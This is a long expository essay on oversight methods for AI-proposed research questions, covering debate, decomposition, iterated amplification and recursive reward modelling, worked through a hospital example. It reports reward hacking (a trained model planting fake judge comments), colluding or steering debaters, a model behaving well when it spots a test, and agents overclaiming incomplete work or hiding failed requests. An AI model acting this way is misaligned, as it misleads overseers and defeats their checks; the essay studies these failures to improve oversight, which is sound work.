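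The theorem assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge never misjudges the final step. It also applies only to questions with a definite answer. The hospital's managers can't count on any of these conditions. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy, and use it to argue that a judge's limits need not limit what the judge can supervise.

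### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, the second system has to know which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported trials in which human debaters lacked this kind of knowledge. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano called these obfuscated arguments and had no remedy for them.

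*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical example. A dishonest system claims that a very large number, which is the product of two secret primes, is itself prime. It divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and says that each contains no factor. A quick test shows both systems that the number is not prime, so both know that one of the ten statements is false. To find out which, they would have to factor the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time if the number is large enough. The honest system can only guess, with a one in ten chance of picking the right range. If the dishonest system divides that range into ten again, the chance of guessing right both times falls to one in a hundred.

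The same thing could happen at the hospital. Suppose an AI system makes 40 adjustments to the patient records, each of them reasonable, and concludes that a new rota would halve readmissions. Its opponent may be sure that the effect is far too large but unable to say which adjustment caused the error.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' remedy lets the opponent be uncertain. One system, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and the two systems repeat the process on that subclaim until a person can check what remains. The prover earns points in proportion to how wrong the estimates turn out to be, provided it named the right direction.

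In the example with the secret primes, the estimator can defeat the false argument without finding the flaw. It gives each range a 90% chance of containing no factor, while remaining certain that one of the ten statements is false. The prover doesn't know which one is false either, so it will probably pick a range that contains no factor. The estimate for that range was only ten percentage points too low, so the prover gains little. If the prover divides that range into ten again, the next estimate will be off by only about one point.

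An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is stable, which means that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. More exactly, if each subclaim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion should have at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, where *ρ* is fairly small. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as erring on the side of safety, but for an overseer it means some good proposals will lose.

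The protection against a dishonest prover needs neither condition, but it holds only on average over many questions. The estimator's work can also grow with the number of subclaims *q* in each step, by a factor of about 2³*ᑫ*. That is about 33,000 for five subclaims and a billion for ten. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

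### A guarantee for each question

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average guarantee with one that holds for every question. In its protocol, the second system can win at once by showing that the first system's argument is too sensitive to small errors. If it can't, it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

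Suppose the first system claims that most of 60 published papers support an assumption, and names 40 that do. If the claim is false, at most 30 papers support the assumption, so the system must be wrong about at least ten of the 40. An opponent who picks one of the 40 at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false statement, even without knowing anything about the papers. But if the first system says that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, one mistake could reverse the result. The opponent would have to check all 50, so under these rules the first system loses for making such a delicate claim.

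The chance of catching a lie shrinks as the debate gets deeper. If the opponent has a one in four chance in each of three rounds, it catches the lie in one debate out of 64. Repeating the debate about 190 times would catch it with 95% probability. Each debate ends with a person checking one small claim, so this takes about 190 checks, while checking every claim in a three-level argument with 60 parts at each level would take 216,000. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better than theirs if it treats human judgment as a black box that gives verdicts but can't be examined.

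Under these rules, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. With the earlier protocol, the estimator's winning strategy depended on how the prover played. Li and colleagues expect their protocol to be easier to train for, but they didn't train any systems with it.

### How an honest winner can still mislead

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different honest arguments can win the same debate, and a system can choose among them for its own reasons. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, a system could prove that it is, but select evidence that also suggests the owners neglected its maintenance. The judge would reach the right verdict but also form an opinion about the owners that nobody had tested.

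In their mathematical model, a debater reports a long series of probabilities and shifts each one slightly in the direction it prefers. Shifts too small for the opponent to challenge have almost no effect on who wins, but over many rounds they can reveal more and more about the debater's hidden message. As a partial fix, Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a run of reports that all lean the same way. With this rule, a debater in the model who shifts its reports by more than a certain amount wins less than 1% of the time, while an honest one still wins at least 60% of the debates in which it is right. But the judge has to do more checking, and smaller shifts can still get through.

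At the hospital, a system might win an honest debate about the rota using only cases in which junior doctors made mistakes. The managers could then correctly decide to study handovers but mistakenly conclude that junior doctors are the problem. The proposed check would compare the system's statements with trusted reference judgments about importance, which the managers don't have. A simpler precaution is to ask the losing side what the winner's examples had in common.

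### Human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. In the main experiment, each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

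The share of correct choices rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate. Another group was given consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. Their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%, which is no real change.

These results are promising but modest. Guessing would give 50%, and the debate group started well below that. The percentages imply that the group had 92 members, too few to show that its final score of 57.6% is better than guessing or the consultancy group's final score. The evidence that the debate group improved is clearer.

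Combining several judges' votes gave the best result. When Carro and colleagues grouped the judges and gave more weight to confident votes, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. An overseer with three or four judges should therefore collect each judge's vote and confidence privately.

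AI judges gained much less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. Most of the other models that Carro and colleagues tested without implanted beliefs showed no clear change. The better models probably knew many of the facts already and had little to learn from a debate.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when AI judges benefit from debate. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for it. Another copy of the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the judge heard only from the proposer.

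The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score. The score averages how well the judge recognises correct solutions and how well it recognises incorrect ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. The last two columns show how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

| Debater, then judge | Task | Change in score with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
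|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the first gain fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues used a simpler prompt. But it is plausible that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks its claims, and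 an overseer can test for both conditions before relying on a debate.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict with or without the later rebuttals 94–99% of the time. For the hospital, this suggests starting with one independent critique of the rota, which takes much less effort than a full debate. Asking a second system to support the proposal is not a substitute, since two separate consultants did no better than one on the programming problems.

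### Training with debate

Overseers might also use debates to train a system to make better proposals. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to write solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution, and the model received a reward if the judge decided that the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

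In the baseline, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that seemed to come from the judge. Well before training ended, almost every solution contained them. The judge's approval kept rising while the solutions got worse. With debate, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there.

| Training method | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with debate | 74.7% |
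| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the correct answers. The gap was only 4.7 points, so the gain was about two points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy didn't fall after peaking. Without correct answers to compare with, developers can't tell when a model has reached its peak, so they can't stop training there.

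The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. In a blog post about the study, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer, but report that even with the limit, the real one used capital letters and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. A short limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

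### What none of the experiments tested

In all three experiments, the researchers had the question and the answer. Carro and colleagues wrote the true and false statements, Elasky and colleagues had tests for the programs and target solutions for the puzzles, and Kenton and colleagues had reference answers. None of the experiments tested whether a debate helps a judge decide if a question nobody asked is important.

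Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective answer, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from one that is merely persuasive or flattering. Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that debate could still help with fuzzy tasks, for instance if a critic points out a confounder hidden in a research proposal. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that future experiments on such tasks could use a more powerful AI judge as a stand-in for the truth. That would be risky for judging importance, because the AI judges in Sinhahajari and colleagues' study mostly preferred GPT-5.5's research questions to the ones that experts favoured.

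An overseer who uses debate on an unposed problem today therefore relies on theory and on results from a different kind of question. The best way to reduce that risk is to make the question about importance resemble those researchers have tested.

### Turn importance into a comparison

"Is the rota question important?" is a poor subject for a debate. Everyone could agree that it is and still disagree about whether to study it. The managers need a claim that one side can accept and the other reject, such as:

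*For the next three months, the network's two analysts should study changes of doctor instead of improving the nurses' telephone calls, because this is likely to prevent more returns a year among the network's own patients.*

The claim compares the proposal with an alternative, which should be the best item already on the network's list, because nearly any question looks worth studying next to a weak one. The claim also specifies the resources (two analysts for three months), the benefit that counts (fewer returns) and whose patients count. The managers should settle these points themselves before the debate, or each system will argue about whichever version helps its case.

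Irving and colleagues have some evidence that fixing the claim in advance helps. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, two AI players took turns showing a simple AI judge one pixel at a time, up to six in total. One player was honest and the other lied about the digit. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name a digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could change its answer. When the judge saw six pixels chosen at random, it was right 59.4% of the time.

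The managers should also ask how much the argument would change if their estimates were slightly off. Suppose the rota will work only if four things are all true: changes of doctor cause returns, a new schedule would reduce those changes, longer shifts would not cancel the benefit, and the doctors would accept the schedule. If each has an independent 56% chance, the chance that all four are true is about 10%, which is the managers' estimate, and the telephone calls are the better choice. If each has a 62% chance, the total is about 15%, and the two projects are equally good. Nobody on the panel could reliably tell 56% from 62%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise being suspicious of any argument that depends so precisely on several rough judgments, and here both sides' arguments do.

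A claim that needs less precision would be a better subject for the debate. The system defending the rota could argue only that three months of work would show whether changes of doctor cause returns. The managers could debate the other three conditions later if they still needed to.

### The opening moves

The system arguing for the rota might begin with the possible gain of 200 fewer returns a year, compared with at most 60 from better telephone calls. The analysts could test the idea with records they already have, by comparing patients admitted just before junior doctors change wards with those admitted earlier.

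Its opponent might reply that the managers' own estimates favour the calls, because the rota is much less likely to work. The two-point difference between matched patients could be due to chance or unclear diagnoses. Finally, the first system's proposed test could not produce a clear result in three months.

Judging all these points could take a long time, so the systems should focus their debate on the one that matters most, which here is probably the test. The first system has already accepted that the evidence is weak, so its case depends on whether three months of work would improve that evidence.

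The opponent could then point out that not every patient admitted just before the junior doctors move will have many changes of doctor, and that some patients admitted earlier will. If the two groups differ by only half as much as the original ones did, the expected difference in returns is one point instead of two. The analysts would need about 9,000 patients in each group to distinguish a difference that small from chance. The first system might answer that five years of records contain enough patients.

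The managers can now have an analyst check the figure of 9,000 and a clerk count how many patients were admitted in those weeks. If there are 12,000 in each group, the opponent's objection fails. If there are 3,000, the first system has lost the point it chose to rely on, and the managers should assign the analysts to the telephone calls unless that system can suggest a better test.

This would not prove that the rota question is important or unimportant. One line of argument represents the whole dispute only if both systems chose their best arguments, and the managers can't be sure of that. They can make the result more reliable by running the debate twice, with the systems swapping sides. If one system wins both times, the judge may be responding to how well it argues rather than to the facts. Limiting each statement to about 100 words and banning bold type and capital letters would remove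 some of the tricks that Kenton and colleagues saw.

### A judge who shares the old framing

Debate can fail if the judge starts with a false belief and the arguments don't change it. Irving and colleagues raised this worry in 2018 because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion.

Carro and colleagues saw something similar in AI judges. They instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. After a debate, accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% among those with the false one, so both groups' verdicts moved further toward the belief they were given. Debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro when it held a false belief, but its accuracy rose only from 4% to 20%.

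At the hospital, the natural judge is one of the analysts who asked for the forecast. If this analyst thinks that the risk of return depends only on the patient, every argument about rotas will seem irrelevant. The opponent doesn't need to lie, because it can keep pointing out how well the old forecast performs. Conversely, a judge who hears the AI system's framing first may forget to question it. Elasky and colleagues found that on logic puzzles, most of the judges' mistakes came from adopting the proposer's way of looking at the problem.

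The managers could include a judge with no stake in either framing, such as the pharmacist they consulted about the rota's importance. They could also ask each judge, before the debate, what fact would change their mind. A judge who can't name one should not decide the outcome. Adding judges who think alike probably won't help. When Carro and colleagues let panels of identical AI models discuss a debate, models in the minority often switched to the majority's answer, and those with the right answer switched more often than those with the wrong one. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

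### Two debaters with the same blind spot

A debater can only point out a flaw that it can recognise. Carro and colleagues had two copies of one model debate each other, and so did Kenton and colleagues. Equal opponents are useful because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one can't expose, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws.

Perhaps neither system in the hospital debate knows that a new name can appear in the "doctor" field because a clerk corrected a mistake. They would then argue about how many times the doctor changed without asking whether the records show this. The debate might look thorough even though the winner would be wrong.

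Using models from different companies may help, though they often learn from similar text. A better safeguard is to have a nurse and a records clerk read the transcript and add any fact that both systems missed. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that the managers can also test the critic beforehand. They could collect 20 old proposals with faults that the network discovered later, then check whether the critic finds more of the faults than the judge does alone. The proposals should come from internal files, since a model's training text may include reports of published failures.

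The systems might also cooperate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that two systems with bad aims could agree to fool the judge. The managers would find this hard to detect from the transcript, so a debate should not replace the checks on data that the system has never seen.

### Disputes that evidence can't settle

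Sometimes the two systems will agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do, as the hospital's manager and the head of the research fund did over whose patients to count. If the rules require a winner, the judge will choose one anyway, and the managers may mistake that choice for a finding of fact.

Irving and colleagues would let a system say that a question can't be answered, if it can defend that claim against its opponent. In their example, a system argues that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. They also warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to say that nobody can know. The managers could therefore allow a system to win by showing that the dispute is about values, but only if it says which values and how the decision depends on them.

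For instance, suppose both systems accept that the new rota would prevent 200 patient returns a year and give each of 300 doctors one extra night shift a month. That is 3,600 extra night shifts a year, or 18 for every return prevented. One system may argue that this is worthwhile and the other that it isn't, but neither can prove it. The managers and doctors have to decide how many extra night shifts preventing one return is worth.

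## Break the judgment into smaller questions

In a debate, the two systems decide which point the judge checks. With decomposition, the overseer splits the whole judgment into smaller questions that are easier to check, gets an answer to each, and combines the answers. Two proposals from 2018 describe how AI systems could help with this, and how developers could use the results to train better systems.

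### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a procedure called iterated amplification:

1. A person receives a hard question and thinks of a smaller one that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the AI system answers the smaller question. The person can ask several more.
3. The person reads the answers and decides how to answer the original question.
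4. The system learns to predict the person's final answer directly, without the steps in between.
5. The person repeats the process, with copies of the improved system as assistants.

At first the system answers at random, so the person can answer only easy questions. Once the system has learned to answer those, the person can combine its answers to answer slightly harder questions, which the system then learns to answer too. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers.

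The standard for a good answer comes from how the person combines the answers to the smaller questions, which usually involves value judgments as well as facts. Because nobody has to supply a correct answer from outside, the method is attractive for problems nobody posed, but the system will also learn any blind spot the person has.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five simple computing tasks. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the question is where an item will be after a given number of moves, such as 40. This can be split into two smaller questions, where the item will be after 20 moves and where another 20 would take it from there. The system learned these tasks almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

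But a hand-written program split the questions in these experiments, and Christiano and colleagues say the results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. They sketch how one such task might be split, a choice between two designs for a public transit system. The cost question divides into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the construction question divides into finding similar projects and looking up what they cost. Somebody still has to decide how to weigh immediate costs against long-term ones.

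### Recursive reward modelling

A reward model learns from people's feedback to predict how they would rate a result, and developers use its ratings to train another system. This fails when the results are too technical or too long for people to rate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposes training a first AI system on simple tasks that people can rate unaided, then having it help people rate the work of a second, more capable system. The second system then helps them rate the work of a third, and so on.

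One example from Leike and colleagues is a system that runs experiments and writes a research paper. An assistant reviews whether the experiments were sound, whether the paper reports them accurately, and whether the paper is clear, novel and interesting. Leike and colleagues assume that judging a paper is easier than writing one, and point out that peer reviewers do it routinely. The assumption is reasonable for judging whether an experiment is sound, but less so for judging whether a paper is interesting, because Hesselberg and colleagues found that grant reviewers agree little with one another.

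The smaller questions must also cover every aspect of the work. If nobody rates an aspect, training may change it in any way, including for the worse. Leike and colleagues suggest that one system could propose the questions and another could look for missing ones. They leave open whether an assistant's small mistakes would grow into larger ones in the systems it helps to train.

### The hospital's tree

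The hospital's managers could split their decision as follows. A clerk with access to the records and rotas could answer the questions at the ends of the branches, except the four marked as judgments.

*Should the network work on changes of doctor instead of better telephone calls?*

- Do changes of doctor cause patients to return?
  - Do the records show real changes of doctor?
    - In 100 stays picked at random, how many new names in the "doctor" field match a handover on the rota?
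  - Do patients with more changes return more often?
    - Over five years, how many patients did the hospitals admit just before junior doctors changed wards, and how many two weeks earlier?
    - How many in each group returned within 30 days?
  - Could something else explain the difference?
    - How many in each group still had no firm diagnosis after two days?
    - Do the groups differ in some other way that matters? (judgment)
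- Could a new rota remove enough of the changes?
  - How many changes would last month's patients have had under the new rota?
  - Would any doctor's hours exceed the legal limit?
  - Would the doctors accept the new rota? (judgment)
- Would it do more good than better telephone calls?
  - How many of last year's returning patients did the nurses never reach?
  - How many extra night shifts is preventing one return worth? (judgment)
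- Do these questions cover everything that matters? (judgment)

The managers shouldn't average the answers, because a rota that breaks the legal limit fails however good the other answers are. If only 40 of the 100 new names match a real handover, the network needs better records before it can trust any figure about changes of doctor. An analyst still has to turn the clerk's counts into an estimate of the effect.

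Seven of the eleven end questions need only counting, and the other four need judgment. Three of those are narrower than "Is the rota question important?" The fourth, whether the list is complete, is no narrower, and for an unposed problem it brings back much of the original difficulty. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about training AI systems to delegate. Rewarding a system for solving its subtasks doesn't show that they were the right subtasks to create.

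### What happened when people tried it

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested decomposition on 191 questions that the AI model GPT-5-mini was unsure about. The model split each question into about nine parts, and non-experts answered the parts it was least confident about. The model then combined the answers.

On questions about long texts, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than for people who received no help. It was 10 points higher on factual questions that needed a web search, but 41.7 points lower on graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from about 30 questions or fewer, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

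Accuracy didn't change on questions about whether an AI system was behaving deceptively, because the smaller questions left out deception. If a conversation was about gardening, the model split the judgment into questions about gardening advice. An AI system could easily do the same with its own proposal, by splitting "Is the rota worth studying?" into a dozen questions about scheduling that leave out the telephone calls. The managers should therefore write the top two levels of the tree themselves.

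In a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items and found a different problem. With a similar form of decomposition, the accuracy of groups of three rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their accuracy on items the model got wrong by itself fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. People agreed with the model more, even when it was wrong. In one dataset, the model had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its answers. Shi and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't prove the assistance caused the change.

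So it would be wise to give the clerk the records and the question but not the system's answer. Shi and colleagues mention earlier research in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its conclusion.

Handing questions to other AI systems has its own risks. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) describes a model that asked a second model to find economic growth figures on the World Bank's website. The site blocked the second model, which didn't report this, so the first kept sending requests that failed in the same way. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents that had to share a document review among several assistants opened 97.3% of the files on average, compared with 86.9% when they worked alone. But when a review was still incomplete, the agents' reports remained misleading. Every question in the hospital's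 tree should therefore allow the answer "could not find out", and the managers should ask which records the system actually opened.

### Why approval is not enough

Decomposition works best when people can judge the pieces. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argued that this may fail on hard-to-supervise tasks, even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. They were writing about AI safety research, where AI systems might gather the evidence on whether the next system is safe to use, but much of their argument applies to other overseers.

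People's approval of a piece of work doesn't show that it is correct. If developers train a system on approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones reviewers miss. A review that finds no mistakes is then weaker evidence of correctness than it would be for human work.

AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an AI system doing research that writes a test of whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested could read the name and behave well for the test. A reviewer might not think to check the file name, because a human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. An AI system's argument might also use concepts that no reviewer can follow.

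Splitting the work into parts doesn't remove these problems, because some of the parts still need judgment. In safety research, somebody has to decide how much they can learn about the real model from an experiment on a deliberately altered one. The hospital's managers have to decide how much they can learn about handovers in an ordinary week from the day when all junior doctors change wards. Current methods rely on one person being able to give a clear and correct verdict on each part, but experts may disagree about both of these questions. Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, though they consider it an open question how often that is true.

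They also describe how the overseer's role could change as research is automated. At first, people choose the research directions and AI systems carry them out. Later, AI systems propose new paradigms and new measures of success, while people evaluate the results and allocate resources, as a funding body does. AI systems would then routinely work on problems that no person had posed. If a system had also chosen the measure of success, any flaw in that measure would affect all the later research that relied on it.

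Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually recovers from bad judgments, because later experiments expose them. They worry about AI safety because a mistaken assessment could put a dangerous system into use before anybody noticed the error. The hospital is in a much better position, because it can try a new rota on one ward and go back to the old one.

### Five reports that may be worth one

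The part of the argument that matters most for decomposition is about combining answers. Suppose a proposal has a 1% chance of being right, and five reports all support it. Each report is three times as likely to be favourable if the proposal is right as if it is wrong. For *n* independent reports,

odds after the reports = odds before × 3*ⁿ*

A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. If each report triples the odds, five independent reports multiply them by 243, to 243 to 99, or a 71% chance. But if all five repeat one source, they count as a single report, and the odds rise only to 3 to 99, or a 3% chance.

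Reports from AI systems are likely to be somewhere between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then *k* judges are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes and five were worth almost as many. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right about 99.99% of the time.

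| How the five reports are related | Independent reports they are worth | Chance that the proposal is right |
|---|---|---|
| All repeat one source | 1 | 3% |
| As closely related as Kohli's judges | About 2 | 8% |
| Independent | 5 | 71% |

The middle row is only a rough guide, because Kohli's formula is for votes rather than for the strength of evidence.

Even a small chance that the reports share a flaw can greatly weaken the evidence they provide. Suppose each report has a 90% chance of being favourable if the proposal is right and a 30% chance if it is wrong, which keeps the ratio at three. Suppose also that the hospital's "doctor" field might be so wrong that all five reports would be favourable whether or not the proposal is right. If the chance of that is 1%, five favourable reports raise the proposal's chance of being right to 33% instead of 71%. If it is 5%, they raise it to 11%.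 The managers would learn more by checking 100 stays against the rota than by commissioning a sixth report from the same data.

A different kind of reviewer also helps more than another similar one. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to label products for online shops, found that 21 combinations of models and instructions were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between people's errors and AI models' errors, compared with 0.60 between the two models they tested. The people in that study worked without AI help, which is another reason not to show the clerk the system's answer first.

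Correlation can also make a proposal more likely to succeed than it looks. The managers estimated a 10% chance for the rota by treating its four conditions, each 56% likely, as independent. If either all four conditions held or none did, the chance would be 56%. So the managers need to know how the answers in their tree depend on one another to combine them correctly.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing oversight method handles this well. Debate, for example, splits a claim into deductive steps that are simple to put back together, whereas an overall assessment has to combine many probabilities that depend on one another in ways nobody may fully know. An overseer could ask an AI system to pick the few reports that matter most, but would then have to trust the system's choice. Engineers who assess the safety of complex systems sometimes draw a network showing which pieces of evidence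 depend on which, and Bowkis and colleagues think this may help. For the hospital, even a list of the data and assumptions behind each report would show whether all five rely on the "doctor" field.

### A more hopeful view

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more optimistic about evaluating AI systems' research. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can check it. In some fields they can watch a number improve, such as a model's error rate. In ordinary empirical science they have to interpret experiments and decide which to run next, but they can keep testing their interpretations against new results, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they can only think and argue, and their disagreements tend to last.

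A new framing is easier to judge if it makes a prediction people can test, however abstract the framing is. Einstein's theory of relativity changed basic concepts, but Carlsmith wouldn't count it as conceptual research in his sense, because people could test its predictions. The rota proposal also makes a testable prediction, about patients admitted just before the junior doctors change wards.

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first, then using it to test and improve the methods for evaluating conceptual research. For example, AI systems could run many experiments on decomposition and debate, or study how systems behave when nobody can check their work. Carlsmith expects commercial pressure to help, because companies that want AI to do biology or design products also need to evaluate the results.

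Carlsmith doesn't expect decomposition to solve everything. A huge team of ordinary online workers probably couldn't evaluate a new piece of string theory, even if it were split into many small tasks. But the goal is to evaluate AI research at the level of the best human experts, which Carlsmith thinks is much easier than evaluating the work of a system far beyond them.

Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that conceptual research is hard to judge and that an overall assessment of safety is partly conceptual. They disagree mainly about how much can safely depend on empirical research. Carlsmith compares empirical safety research with physics and biology, where people have evaluated results well. Bowkis and colleagues reply, in effect, that experiments that look easy to check involve many small judgments, such as what to test and how to interpret an odd result, and that errors in these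 judgments can build up in the final assessment. They also think physics did well because repeated mistakes were tolerable there.

Carlsmith's optimism seems justified for the hospital, because most of the questions in the tree are empirical and the managers can reverse a bad decision. It is less reassuring for a proposal that nobody could test for decades, or whose failure would be very hard to undo.

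### Remedies and whether anyone has tried them

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can check but novices can't, so that the experts' answers show whether a method helps the novices. Elasky and colleagues mention similar experiments from 2022 on whether AI models could help non-experts approximate expert judgment. Xu and colleagues ran a small trial of this kind on graduate-level science questions, and decomposition made the novices perform much worse. But the questions had known answers, so even a good result wouldn't have shown that novices could judge the importance of a research question. Success with current systems also might not last. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study of four games in which every oversight method worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

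Overseers could also use completed research whose outcome they already know but which is too recent for the AI system to have learned about. Bowkis and colleagues suggest this as future work and report no results.

They also propose condensing a large body of research into a few new papers. One AI system would write the papers, and another would try to predict the conclusions of the original research from them alone. The better the predictions, the higher the new papers would score. People would then have fewer papers to check and fewer correlations to consider. This method is also untested, and it can reward repeating a mistake. If 50 reports on handovers all relied on the faulty "doctor" field, a new paper that repeated their mistake would score higher than one that corrected it, because the second AI system could use it to predict the reports' conclusions more accurately.

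## Fund small tests and keep a record of decisions

The hospital's managers have consulted a panel, an AI judge and two debating systems, and they still can't say how important the rota question is. They can act without settling that. A small test may be worth running even if the proposal will probably fail, because the test costs much less than the programme it might lead to.

### When a pilot is worth its cost

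Suppose the panel has rejected the rota, and the managers now see a 4% chance that the AI system's framing is right, meaning that changes of doctor cause returns and a new rota would prevent them. (Their original 10% would fall to about 4% if the panel rejects 36% of right ideas and 95% of wrong ones.) If the framing is right, they expect to gain €20 million, by preventing 200 returns a year for ten years at €10,000 each. Changing the rotas throughout the network would cost €2 million. If they went straight ahead, the average result would be

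0.04 × €20 million − €2 million = −€1.2 million

They could first spend €50,000 on a pilot. If the framing is right, the pilot has an 80% chance of passing. If the framing is wrong, the pilot still has a 10% chance of passing. Out of 1,000 proposals like this one, 40 would be right and 32 of those would pass, but so would 96 of the 960 wrong ones. A pass therefore raises the chance that the framing is right to 32 in 128, or 25%. The full programme would then be worth 0.25 × €20 million − €2 million = €3 million on average. Since 12.8% of pilots pass, the whole plan is worth

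0.128 × €3 million − €50,000 = €334,000

This is an average over many such proposals. Each pilot has an 87% chance of failing, and three out of four programmes that follow a pass will lose €2 million. A national fund can rely on the average, but one hospital network might reasonably refuse the risk.

The table shows how far each estimate could move, with the others unchanged, before the plan stopped being worthwhile.

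| Input | Estimate | Plan breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the framing is right | 4% | 1.7% |
| Gain if it is right | €20 million | €9.6 million |
| Cost of the full programme | €2 million | €4.6 million |
| Cost of the pilot | €50,000 | €384,000 |
| Share of right framings that pass | 80% | 34% |
| Share of wrong framings that pass | 10% | 27% |

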